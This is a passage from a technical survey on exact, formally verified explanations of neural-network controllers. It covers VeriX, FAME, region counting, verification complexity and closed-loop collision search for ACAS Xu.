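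The designers of a controller with a few physical inputs know the range of each one, so free inputs can vary over their full ranges instead of a small box if the verification tool can handle the larger query. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) both define explanations this way. For the docking network, the free inputs would range over every distance, speed and heading in its operating domain. Some combinations would be physically impossible. Including them can make the explanation longer but not false, and an engineer can add constraints to exclude them. Even then, the guarantee applies only when the fixed inputs have exactly their current values, and a ship may never have exactly the same heading error again.

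The bounded form was first applied to text. In *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, Falconmore (2022) let each free word vary only among its nearest neighbours in meaning. She also used the method to repair Anchor's if-then rules by finding the smallest addition that makes each rule sufficient. An engineer could repair a readable but unreliable explanation in the same way.

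### VeriX and VeriX+

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies greedy deletion to image networks, using the verification tool Marabou for the queries. It changes each pixel on its own, measures how much the network's confidence drops, and then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. On the robot, setting $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score by 2 and setting $x_3$ to 0 lowers it by 3, so this rule would leave $x_3$ until last and find the minimum explanation. In general, the rule is not guaranteed to find one. Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal", by which they mean minimal.

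On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. VeriX also gives a counterfactual for each pixel in an explanation, which is the altered image that the verifier found when VeriX tried to free that pixel.

When the verifier can't settle a query, VeriX keeps the pixel. This is a safe way to fail, because the assessor gets an explanation that may be larger than necessary but is still sufficient. With a faster verifier that fails to prove some true properties, the average digit explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

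Wu and colleagues report that VeriX's explanations were robust in 100% of cases, whereas only 37 of 100 Anchor explanations for digits passed a test with 1,000 perturbations. The two figures measure different things, because the Anchor test pasted the chosen pixels onto other images, while VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to 5% in each free pixel.

The researchers also tested VeriX on a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using pictures from a camera on the wing. A controller would then steer by this estimate. The explanations mostly followed the painted lines but also included a patch at the bottom of the picture, apparently because the network checks whether the centreline is there. The guarantee doesn't support Wu and colleagues' inference that modest disturbances, such as a change in brightness, would not compromise taxiing. It holds only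 if the pixels in the explanation stay exactly the same, and a change in brightness alters them too. Those pixels are in the explanation because the verifier either found a change of at most 5% that moves the estimate too far or failed to rule one out.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) improved the method with VeriX+, presented in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a guaranteed lower bound on the chosen class's score when only that pixel changes by up to $\varepsilon$. It checks the pixels with the highest bounds first because they are the least likely to matter. This order reduced the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels for one traffic-sign network but made little difference for digits.

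VeriX+ also saves queries by trying to free half of the remaining pixels at once. If the decision can't change, a single query frees the whole batch. If it can, the algorithm splits the batch and tries again. This gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in the same order. Another search procedure, QuickXplain, produces slightly smaller explanations but takes somewhat more work.

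The size of an explanation was also related to whether the network's answer was correct. On a digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. A classifier that used both size and the network's confidence told right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. This might help decide which cases a person should review, but the link between size and correctness is only statistical, even though the explanations themselves are exact.

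### Freeing many inputs at once

Processing features in sequence is slow, but testing them all in parallel and freeing every one that passes can fail. In the robot example, each of the three inputs passes on its own at $(1,1,1)$, because changing it alone never changes the decision. Freeing all three, however, allows $(0,0,0)$, where the robot doesn't turn left. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, frees features in batches by using a bound that accounts for their combined effect.

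FAME first computes a linear function that is guaranteed to lie above the amount by which a rival class $i$ outscores the chosen class $c$, anywhere in the box. Let $\bar b^{\,i}$ be the value of this function at the original input, which is normally negative, and let $c_{i,j}$ be the most that feature $j$ could add to it. FAME can free a whole set $A$ if

$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \ne c} \Bigl( \bar b^{\,i} + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j} \Bigr) \le 0.$$

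The predicted class starts with a margin over each other class. Each freed feature uses up part of that margin, and every margin must stay above zero. FAME chooses which features to free greedily, starting with those that use the smallest share of the margins.

For the robot, we need a lower bound on the score. A ReLU is never negative, so dropping the second one gives $3x_3 - 1$, which equals 2 at the current input. Changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ can't lower this bound, while changing $x_3$ can lower it by 3. FAME's rule would therefore free $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and keep $x_3$. But a ReLU is also never less than its input, so $3x_3 + 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3$ is an equally valid bound. It equals 4 at the current input, and freeing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers it by 2 each, to 0, but the robot needs a score above 0. With this bound, only one of them can be freed, and the result might be $\{x_2, x_3\}$, which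 is sufficient but not minimal.

Loose bounds are a serious problem in deep networks, so FAME tightens them in rounds. It considers only inputs in which at most $m$ features change, computes bounds for that smaller set, and frees a batch of no more than $m$ features. It then repeats the process with the freed features allowed to vary, and finally tests the remaining features individually. On a residual network that classifies small colour photographs, a single round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full procedure. The individual tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images.

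FAME can also measure how far its result is from a minimal explanation. It runs quick adversarial attacks to show which features must stay in the explanation. These attacks can run in parallel, unlike freeing, because a feature that can't be freed now can't be freed later either. The number of features still undecided is an upper bound on the distance, and VeriX+ can then settle them with exact queries. On one digit network, an average of 44 pixels remained undecided, and VeriX+ removed fewer than one of them. On another, 104 remained and it removed about nine. These figures measure the distance to a nearby minimal explanation, which may not be the smallest one. On the robot, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ would have a distance of zero despite being twice as large as necessary.

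Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller than those of VeriX+. Their own results support this for three of the four networks:

| Network | VeriX+, as first published | VeriX+, rerun for comparison | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 180 | 280 | 225 | 224 |
| Digits, convolutional | 101 | 160 | 122 | 114 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 334 | 313 | 333 | 333 |
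| Traffic signs, convolutional | 356 | 338 | 322 | 322 |

The average rerun explanation for digits has over 50% more pixels than the average Wu and colleagues published for the same networks and $\varepsilon$. Timeouts or a different selection of images could explain this. FAME's explanations are clearly smaller than the published ones on only one network, so its speed is more credible than its advantage in size. None of the four networks is a controller.

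### Ruling out one dangerous action

A VeriX-style explanation guarantees the decision against every alternative, so the easiest alternative to reach largely determines which features it contains. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object that this alternative may be the wrong one to focus on. Their network most easily confuses a stop sign with a "no passing" sign, but confusing it with a 60 kph sign would be far more dangerous.

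The ViTaX method lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the features by how strongly they can push the network towards that class, then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked ones can change by up to $\varepsilon$ without that class winning. Here the listed features vary and the others stay fixed. In the terms of the definition above, the unlisted features are sufficient to rule out one class within the box. This is a weaker guarantee than VeriX's, because a third class could still win. For a docking controller, though, an engineer may care much more about ruling out full thrust towards the quay than about keeping the exact command.

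### From fixed values to regions

Explanations that fix a feature at one exact value cover very few inputs when the features are continuous. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, treat them as the narrowest case of a more general kind, in which the explanation can be any condition on the inputs that guarantees the decision. They illustrate this with a network whose three inputs range from 0 to 4. It chooses the first class if

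$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_3) \ge 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 - x_3).$$

The sample $(1,1,3)$ gets the first class. The first three conditions below come from Kolárik and colleagues, and the fourth comes from working through the algebra.

| Condition that guarantees the first class | Share of the input space |
|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$ | 0 (a line) |
| $x_1$ from 1 to 4 and $x_3$ from 3 to 4 | 19% |
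| $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$ | 50% |
| $6x_1 + 5x_3 \ge 4x_2$ | 91% (every input in the class) |

To get intervals, an algorithm can start from a minimal explanation and widen the range of each fixed feature as far as the verifier allows. The resulting box again depends on the order of the features. If the algorithm widens $x_1$ first, $x_1$ can range from 1/6 to 4, but $x_3$ can then range only from 3 to 4, and the box covers 24% of the space. If it widens $x_3$ first, $x_3$ can range from 2 to 4 and $x_1$ from 1 to 4, and the box covers 37.5%.

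A box can't express a trade-off between features, such as $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$. Kolárik and colleagues' tool SpEXplAIn finds such conditions using Craig interpolation. A solver first proves that an input equal to the sample can't get a different decision. Interpolation then uses the proof to derive a weaker condition on the inputs that still excludes any other decision. On a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical indicators, these conditions followed the decision boundary much more closely than boxes did. However, they can be long and hard to read, and the tool is more sensitive than VeriX to the number of hidden layers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes extending such explanations to deeper networks by reasoning about one layer at a time.

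Intervals are probably the best compromise for a controller. They give rules such as "The ship slows down whenever the obstacle is between 5 and 12 metres away and its speed is above 1 metre per second." An operator can check such a rule against experience, and it covers states that the ship will encounter again.

### What a list of sufficient inputs leaves out

A sufficient-input explanation identifies inputs that determine the action, but it doesn't describe how the network computes the action from them. If the robot's weight on $x_3$ were 30 instead of 3, its explanations at $(1,1,1)$ would be the same, but the linear formula for a region would show the difference.

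An exact explanation also doesn't establish that the controller's action is right. In one of the taxiing examples, the network estimated that the aircraft was 1.55 metres from the centreline when the true distance was 1.75 metres. The explanation lists pixels that keep the estimate close to 1.55 metres, and it would be just as valid if the aircraft were about to leave the taxiway.

A minimal explanation may also fail to reveal a hazard. An assessor who receives $\{x_1, x_2\}$ for the robot learns that it turns left whenever the target is on the left and the left side is clear, which sounds reasonable. The other minimal explanation, $\{x_3\}$, means that an obstacle on the right is enough to make the robot turn left even if the left side is blocked. Both explanations are exact, and which one the assessor sees depends only on the order of deletion. Finding the hazard reliably requires fixing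 $x_2$ at 0 and asking the verifier whether the robot can still turn left. The verifier would return an input such as $(0,0,1)$.

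## What exact explanation costs in computation and in readability

A verifier only has to try four inputs to find out whether the robot can turn left while its left side is blocked. The docking network has nine inputs and 800 hidden units, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to answer every question about a network like that quickly. Verifiers often do answer quickly, but their success depends on the size of the network, the range of inputs in the question and the strength of the guarantee the assessor wants. Some exact answers are also far too long to read.

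### Why the worst case is hard

For ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to check given the right activation pattern, because a linear program can then find the input. But a fast method for every such query would also give fast methods for many other well-known hard problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

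Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that shows where the difficulty comes from, because it turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has $v$ yes-or-no variables and $c$ clauses, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. One hidden layer with $c + 2v$ units is enough. Take the clause "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

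$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Values between 0 and 1 would be a loophole, so two more units per variable compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all of these quantities zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly too.

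Finding a minimum sufficient-input explanation is harder still. The question is whether some set of at most $k$ features fixes the decision:

$$\exists E \subseteq F,\ |E| \le k \quad \forall x \in D:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = c.$$

Checking each candidate $E$ takes a verification query, and there are exponentially many candidates. The problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which puts it one level above NP. Under standard assumptions, an algorithm would need exponentially many verification queries in the worst case, even if each were answered instantly.

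Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, credit this result to a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues, which also showed that finding a minimum explanation is NP-hard even for a readable model like a decision tree. Finding the smallest contrastive set is NP-hard for networks but takes only polynomial time for trees.

The extra level of difficulty matters much less for a controller with few inputs. Nine inputs have 512 subsets, so 512 queries are always enough to find a minimum explanation, and greedy deletion finds a minimal one with nine queries. If every query took 116 seconds, the time the competition allows for each ACAS Xu property, 512 queries would take about 17 hours and nine would take about 17 minutes. For an image of 784 pixels, the number of subsets has 237 digits.

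### Networks that are easier to explain

A designer can avoid some of this cost by choosing a different kind of network. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

In a neural additive model, we can calculate separately how far each input could push the total towards a different decision. Suppose the score is 5 above the threshold, and four inputs could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4. Letting the first two vary could lower the score by at most 3, so the decision would hold. Letting any three vary could lower it by at least 6, so at most two can vary, and the other two inputs are a minimum explanation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* turns this into an algorithm that computes bounds on each input's effect, just tight enough to sort the inputs, and then runs a binary search through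 the sorted list. The paper proves that this search needs only a logarithmic number of queries.

The drawback is that the inputs can't interact. A docking controller should probably respond more strongly to a heading error when the quay is close, and a sum of separate functions can't express that. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again if each term may depend on even a small, fixed number of inputs. It also describes how to avoid this hardness when the inputs fall into separate small groups and interact only within them, because the algorithm can treat each group as a single input.

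This method found smaller explanations than greedy deletion on all nine tabular datasets. On a German credit dataset, its explanations averaged 31% of the features instead of 66%, and took under four minutes to compute instead of 51. But on California Housing, which has few features, greedy deletion was about five times faster and its explanations were only slightly larger. Controllers with few physical inputs probably resemble that case, although none of the nine datasets is a control task.

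Bassan and colleagues study a weaker guarantee, in which the explanation only has to preserve the decision with some probability. Under this guarantee, even a minimal explanation of a single decision is hard to find, because fixing another input can lower the probability. If all eight of the robot's input combinations are equally likely, it turns left with probability 5/8, but once $x_1$ is fixed at 0, the probability falls to 1/2. Greedy deletion can therefore stop before it reaches a minimal explanation.

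Averaged over all decisions, fixing another input never lowers the probability, so greedy deletion finds a minimal global explanation. The researchers proved that this takes polynomial time even for a neural network, as long as the distribution is a fixed dataset. A fault that no input in the dataset triggers therefore has no effect on the result.

### How many regions a network really has

A network with $N$ hidden units has $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, but most of them have no region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that, for random weights and $n$ inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

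$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where the constant $T$ depends on how steep the network is and how its biases are distributed. A simpler estimate for the whole input space is $N^n/n!$.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Conceivable patterns | $N^n/n!$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 20, on a two-dimensional slice | 2 | 60 | $10^{18}$ | 1,800 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
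| Docking network | 9 | 800 | $7 \times 10^{240}$ | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |

Hanin and Rolnick tested the estimate by counting regions on two-dimensional slices while training networks to recognise handwritten digits. The counts started near $N^2/2$, dipped slightly and then recovered, and they stayed in that range even when the networks had to memorise random data. To produce exponentially many patterns, a typical hidden unit would have to switch on and off many times as the input moves, and training rarely produces weights that do this. However, the theorem concerns an average over random weights, so it doesn't limit the number of regions in any particular controller.

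Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, list a network's regions by adding one hidden unit at a time and splitting a region only if the unit's boundary crosses it. The computation grows in proportion to the number of regions and the number of inputs. At an optimistic million regions per second, it would take about six hours for a network with as many regions as estimated for ACAS Xu and roughly 12 million years for the docking network.

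The two researchers also compared their method with random sampling, giving both the same computing time. On random networks with one layer of 128 units, sampling found 100% of the regions for two inputs, 77% for four and 35% for eight. Sampling tends to miss small regions, which could contain a narrow fault. The true share it found may be even lower, because the 386,566 regions they counted for eight inputs presumably cover only part of the input space. In general position, 128 boundaries would divide the whole space into about 1.5 trillion regions.

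The same limit applies to the exact decision trees of Chang and colleagues, who proved that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. In earlier constructions, it could grow exponentially. But the tree needs at least one leaf per region, and the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of inputs. With nine inputs, doubling the width of a single-layer network multiplies the number of regions by about 500.

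### Sound over-approximation

Verifiers usually avoid visiting every region by computing a sound over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some it can't. If the whole set is safe, the network is safe, but if part of the set is unsafe, the network may have a fault or the unsafe outputs may all be ones it can't produce.

The simplest version computes a lowest and highest value for each hidden unit and combines them as if the units varied independently. For the braking controller with gaps from 25 to 35 m, this gives a score between −7,985 and 8,025. The true score is between 15 and 25, so the car always brakes at these gaps and the alarm is false. The false alarm occurs because three large terms in the score nearly cancel, but the method allows one to be at its highest while the others are at their lowest.

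Splitting the range removes the false alarm. For gaps from $a$ to $b$, the lower limit on the score works out as

$$50 - b - 800(b-a),$$

which is above zero for pieces 2 to 3 cm wide at these gaps. About 400 such pieces prove that the car brakes from 25 to 35 m. Keeping track of how each unit depends on the input is much more efficient. All four units are on throughout this range, so linear bounds give the exact formula $50 - x$ and prove the same thing in a single step.

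Neither splitting nor better bounds could remove the alarm between 20.075 and 20.125 m, because the car really doesn't brake there. The set must contain every possible output, including the faulty ones, however narrow the strip is.

Modern verifiers combine these steps in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and run the network on inputs that look like violations to check whether any are real. A split can divide the range of an input or fix a hidden unit as on or off. For a ReLU network, a verifier that splits on hidden units gives an exact answer if it has enough time, but with a time limit it may return "unknown". α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses branch and bound.

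An engineer can also turn a surrogate into a sound over-approximation by proving a limit on its error. One of the competition's benchmarks uses this approach for a controller that taxis an aircraft. The benchmark's proposers approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each covering part of the state space. For each part, the verifiers must prove that the controller's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. If the proof succeeds, the formula plus its margin is an exact statement about the controller. But the controller steers by camera images, and the proof covers only those that a second network can generate from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that describe visual conditions.

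### How far the tools reach

The table shows average times for explanations and time limits for the competition's verification tasks. The limits don't mean that any tool solved every task.

| Source | Network | Inputs | Size | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Digits, fully connected | 784 pixels | 20 hidden units | 9 s | Sufficient within a small box |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | The same, finished with VeriX+ | 784 pixels | 20 hidden units | 14 s | Sufficient and minimal |
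| Boumazouza and colleagues | Photographs, residual | 1,024 pixels | 2 residual blocks | 32 min | Sufficient |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, fully connected | 784 pixels | 100 hidden units | 48 s | Sufficient, and minimal if no query timed out |
| De Palma and colleagues | Photographs, convolutional | 1,024 pixels | 24,600 hidden units | 19 min | Sufficient, with 252 pixels undecided |
| De Palma and colleagues | Photographs, convolutional | 1,024 pixels | 230,000 hidden units | 109 min | Sufficient, with 266 pixels undecided |
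| Ladner and colleagues | Nine control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Limit of 6 h for all queries | A safety certificate holds in every state |
| Ladner and colleagues | ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 hidden units | Limit of 116 s per query | A stated property holds over a range of inputs |
| Ladner and colleagues | VGG-16, photographs | 150,528 | 138 million parameters | Limit of 6 h for all queries | The class survives small pixel changes |

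FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, gets much of its speed by not requiring explanations to be minimal. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, it took 7 seconds, compared with 185 for VeriX+. Using VeriX+ to make FAME's result minimal brought the total to 138 seconds. For the small digit network in the table, this combined method saved almost no time over VeriX+ alone. On the residual network, exact methods ran out of time or memory, so only FAME's explanation was available.

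*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FAVEX, which speeds up greedy deletion by reusing work from one query in the next. On small networks, it was up to 34 times faster than one-by-one deletion and up to 16 times faster than the batch search of VeriX+. For large networks, the researchers also changed what happens when the verifier runs out of time. VeriX keeps the pixel fixed in that case, which leaves few pixels free to vary, so later queries rarely find a counterexample. On the largest photograph network in the table, this approach took seven hours per image and found no counterexamples.

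FAVEX can instead mark such a pixel as unknown and let it vary in later queries. On the same network, it found counterexamples for an average of 467 pixels and left 266 unknown. Fixing both groups still guarantees the decision, although some of the unknown pixels may not need to be fixed. De Palma and colleagues say that explaining one image takes around an hour for networks of this size, 17 million parameters. The averages for this network come from only three images. Its developers had also trained it to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably take longer.

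The docking network has about as many parameters as the 100-unit network in the table, but eight times as many hidden units. De Palma and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a query depends mainly on how many units could be either on or off for the inputs being checked. In a small box around one state, most units are likely to be fixed on or off, so a query should be quick. Over the whole harbour, many more units could switch. But nine inputs are few enough that splitting their ranges can help a great deal, which isn't true of 1,024 pixels.

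Local explanations of the docking network therefore look quite feasible, while proving properties over large parts of its operating domain looks plausible but uncertain. Listing all its regions is infeasible. The competition's control tasks are encouraging for smaller controllers, since each query covers the entire state space and includes a model of the system's motion. Controllers that read camera images are much harder to analyze, and an assessor should expect guarantees only for small changes to particular images.

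These guarantees also depend on the software that produces them. Verifiers and networks both round numbers, so an input close to a decision boundary may break a property on one computer and not on another. The organisers of the 2026 competition accept a counterexample as proof of a violation only if the network breaks the property, with no tolerance, when they run it in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but not independent of the environment. Verifiers can also have bugs. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one, and one benchmark includes hidden violations that ordinary searches tend to miss, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. A safety case that cites a proof should name the tool and its version, and agreement from a second tool would strengthen the case.

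### What people can read

Before simplification, a linear-region explanation of the docking network has 800 inequalities with nine coefficients and a constant each, or 8,000 numbers. Most of the inequalities are redundant, and a counting argument gives an idea of how many remain. For a single hidden layer of $m$ units in general position, the number of regions is

$$R(m,n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}.$$

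The other $m-1$ boundaries cut each unit's boundary into $R(m-1, n-1)$ faces, and every face borders two regions. The average number of faces per region is therefore

$$\frac{2m\,R(m-1,\,n-1)}{R(m,n)} \approx 2n \quad \text{when } m \text{ is much larger than } n.$$

With nine inputs, an exact explanation has about 18 inequalities containing 180 numbers, plus any comparisons between actions. The count may differ for deeper networks. An engineer could work through 180 numbers at a desk, but an operator could not do so while trying to understand why the ship just turned.

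A sufficient-input explanation of the same decision has at most nine items. On images, the lists get long again, averaging 457 of 784 pixels for the largest digit network De Palma and colleagues tested. In one example, they found the full set too coarse to be meaningful, whereas the pixels with counterexamples pointed to a recognisable change in the shape of the digit. Separating the pixels the verifier had settled from those it hadn't made the explanation easier to interpret, but no shorter.

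Trees are readable one path at a time. One of Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees has about 1,800 leaves and would fill 36 pages if printed as rules, 50 to a page. If the tree were balanced, though, a single decision would take only about 11 tests. Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold, but the exact trees of Chang and colleagues use a weighted sum of all the inputs in each test, so even a short path is hard to follow.

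There is little evidence from actual readers. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which sufficient and contrastive explanations helped people predict a model's output better than feature scores did. One of these studies introduced Anchor, whose rules often have exceptions, so it supports the format of these explanations rather than their exactness. Boumazouza and colleagues compare explanations by size alone, reasoning that the verifier already guarantees that each one is sufficient. Size is at best a rough guide to readability, because twenty scattered pixels can be harder to interpret than fifty that form an edge.

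### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's weights to work out the algorithm it has learned, have measured a similar trade-off between length and precision. In their compact-proofs method, a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how it works, and returns a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should let the program prove a tighter bound with less computation.

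Suppose the braking controller should brake below 50 m and not above. A short proof shows that the score is $50 - x$ everywhere except between 20 and 20.2 m, and assumes the controller is wrong throughout that stretch. This guarantees an accuracy of 99.8% over uniformly distributed gaps. A longer proof also finds the two points in that stretch where the decision changes, which raises the guarantee to the true accuracy, 99.95%.

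*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports applying several proof strategies to 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations and its tightness by the ratio of the proven accuracy limit to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs gave looser limits. Proofs that drew on less understanding of the network tended to be longer, though the researchers call that correlation only suggestive. They measured understanding by how many free parameters would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions about the network's structure were correct.

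*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general test of explanations, measuring accuracy by how tight the proof is and simplicity by how short it is. The trade-off suggests that proofs for larger networks will have to be very long or quite loose unless researchers understand those networks well, but an experiment on small transformers can't show how quickly the computation needed grows with network size.

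A proven limit on accuracy, like a fidelity score, describes an average over a distribution of inputs, so neither proof about the braking controller shows whether the car brakes at a particular gap.

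## From single decisions to whole runs of the controlled system

An engineer could know exactly what the braking controller does at every gap and still not know whether the car crashes. That also depends on the car's speed, how often the controller decides, and what the car does between decisions.

### The same fault in different loops

The braking controller fails to brake at gaps between about 20.075 and 20.125 m. Suppose the gap closes at 10 m/s and the controller decides 100 times a second. Its decisions are 10 cm apart, so at most one can fall in that range. If one does, the car loses a hundredth of a second of braking and needs about 10 cm more to stop. Now suppose the controller decides only once, when its sensor first detects an obstacle. If the obstacle first appears at 20.1 m, the car never brakes. The network is the same in both cases, so every exact explanation of it is also the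 same.

A car can also crash when its controller makes every decision correctly. A controller without the fault brakes at every gap below 50 m, which meets the requirement. But a car travelling at 30 m/s and decelerating at 5 m/s² needs 90 m to stop, so it still hits a stationary obstacle.

An open-loop property concerns a single pass through the network, while a closed-loop property concerns whole runs of the controlled system. Proving a closed-loop property therefore requires a model of how the machine moves.

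### Searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has long been a standard test for verification tools, but mostly for open-loop properties, such as whether the system advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the aircraft collide, and found collisions with an early prototype. This does not show that later versions of the system are unsafe.

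The system originally looked up its advice in a large table, which its developers compressed about a thousandfold into 45 ReLU networks. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Once a second, the appropriate network takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading and both speeds. It advises the protected aircraft to do nothing, or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. In this study, a collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 ft apart.

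Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and a protected aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions favour the controller and describe special cases of real flight, so a collision under them shows a real fault in the controller.

To make the problem finite, the researchers rounded the state before it reached the network. At first they rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a program can simply run it on them, whatever its size or architecture. The search starts from the collisions:

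1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them, counting each possible last advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing.
2. For each cell, compute which states one second earlier would lead into it under that advisory.
3. Round those states, run the networks on them, and keep only the states where a network really gives that advisory.
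4. Repeat from the states that remain, until there are none left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is beyond the system's range.

Step 2 is exact because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate is constant, so multiplying by one matrix moves the system back one second. If the search runs out of states for every cell, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a point beyond the system's range, the rounded system has a run that ends in a collision.

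Such a run might not end in a collision without the rounding, so Bak and Tran simulated the original networks from the same starting point. If the aircraft missed each other, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

### The collisions it found

The first search usually took less than a minute to find a starting point from which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. The researchers published four such runs in detail.

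| Protected aircraft | Intruder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The aircraft had already left the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft reached the same altitude 498.5 ft apart, just inside the limit |
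| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn late in a run of 159 seconds |

The run in which the system turned the aircraft back is probably the most worrying. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

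In the run with the slow intruder, the advisory switched just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. It can't be the whole cause, because in the other three runs the angle jumped the opposite way, from π to −π, without any change in the advisory. A list of the network's linear regions would not reveal the problem, because only someone who knows how the software computes the angle can tell that the two values describe the same situation.

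Many of the collisions involved a slow protected aircraft, so the researchers tried to prove safety at higher speeds. With finer rounding, they proved that the rounded system is safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, where further refinement led them to the collision at 964 ft/s.

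The collisions also occur with the original networks, as anyone can confirm by replaying them. The proof covers only the rounded system, which may give different advice from the original near the edge of a rounding cell. Developers could remove this difference by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran expect such a controller to perform only slightly worse, and they think certifiers might like it because it behaves like a large lookup table. The proof could also miss collisions, because the method checks for them only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,000 ft/s each cross the whole collision zone in half a second, so they could collide between checks.

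Random simulation would have found some of these faults. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and a hundred more with a changing altitude difference. The batches averaged 17.07 collisions at the same altitude and 0.07 with a changing altitude difference. A tester who ran one batch of the second kind would therefore see no collision about 93% of the time. By the rule of three, the tester could then correctly report a collision rate below two in a million without having discovered that the system can fail.

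The simulations also missed collisions in which the protected aircraft flew very fast. Their collisions mostly involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. The paper's text reverses the two speeds, but its figures are clear. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest protected aircraft to collide in 150 million simulations flew at 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s. With changing altitude, the fastest speeds were 343 ft/s in the simulations and 964 ft/s in the search.

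### Explaining several steps at once

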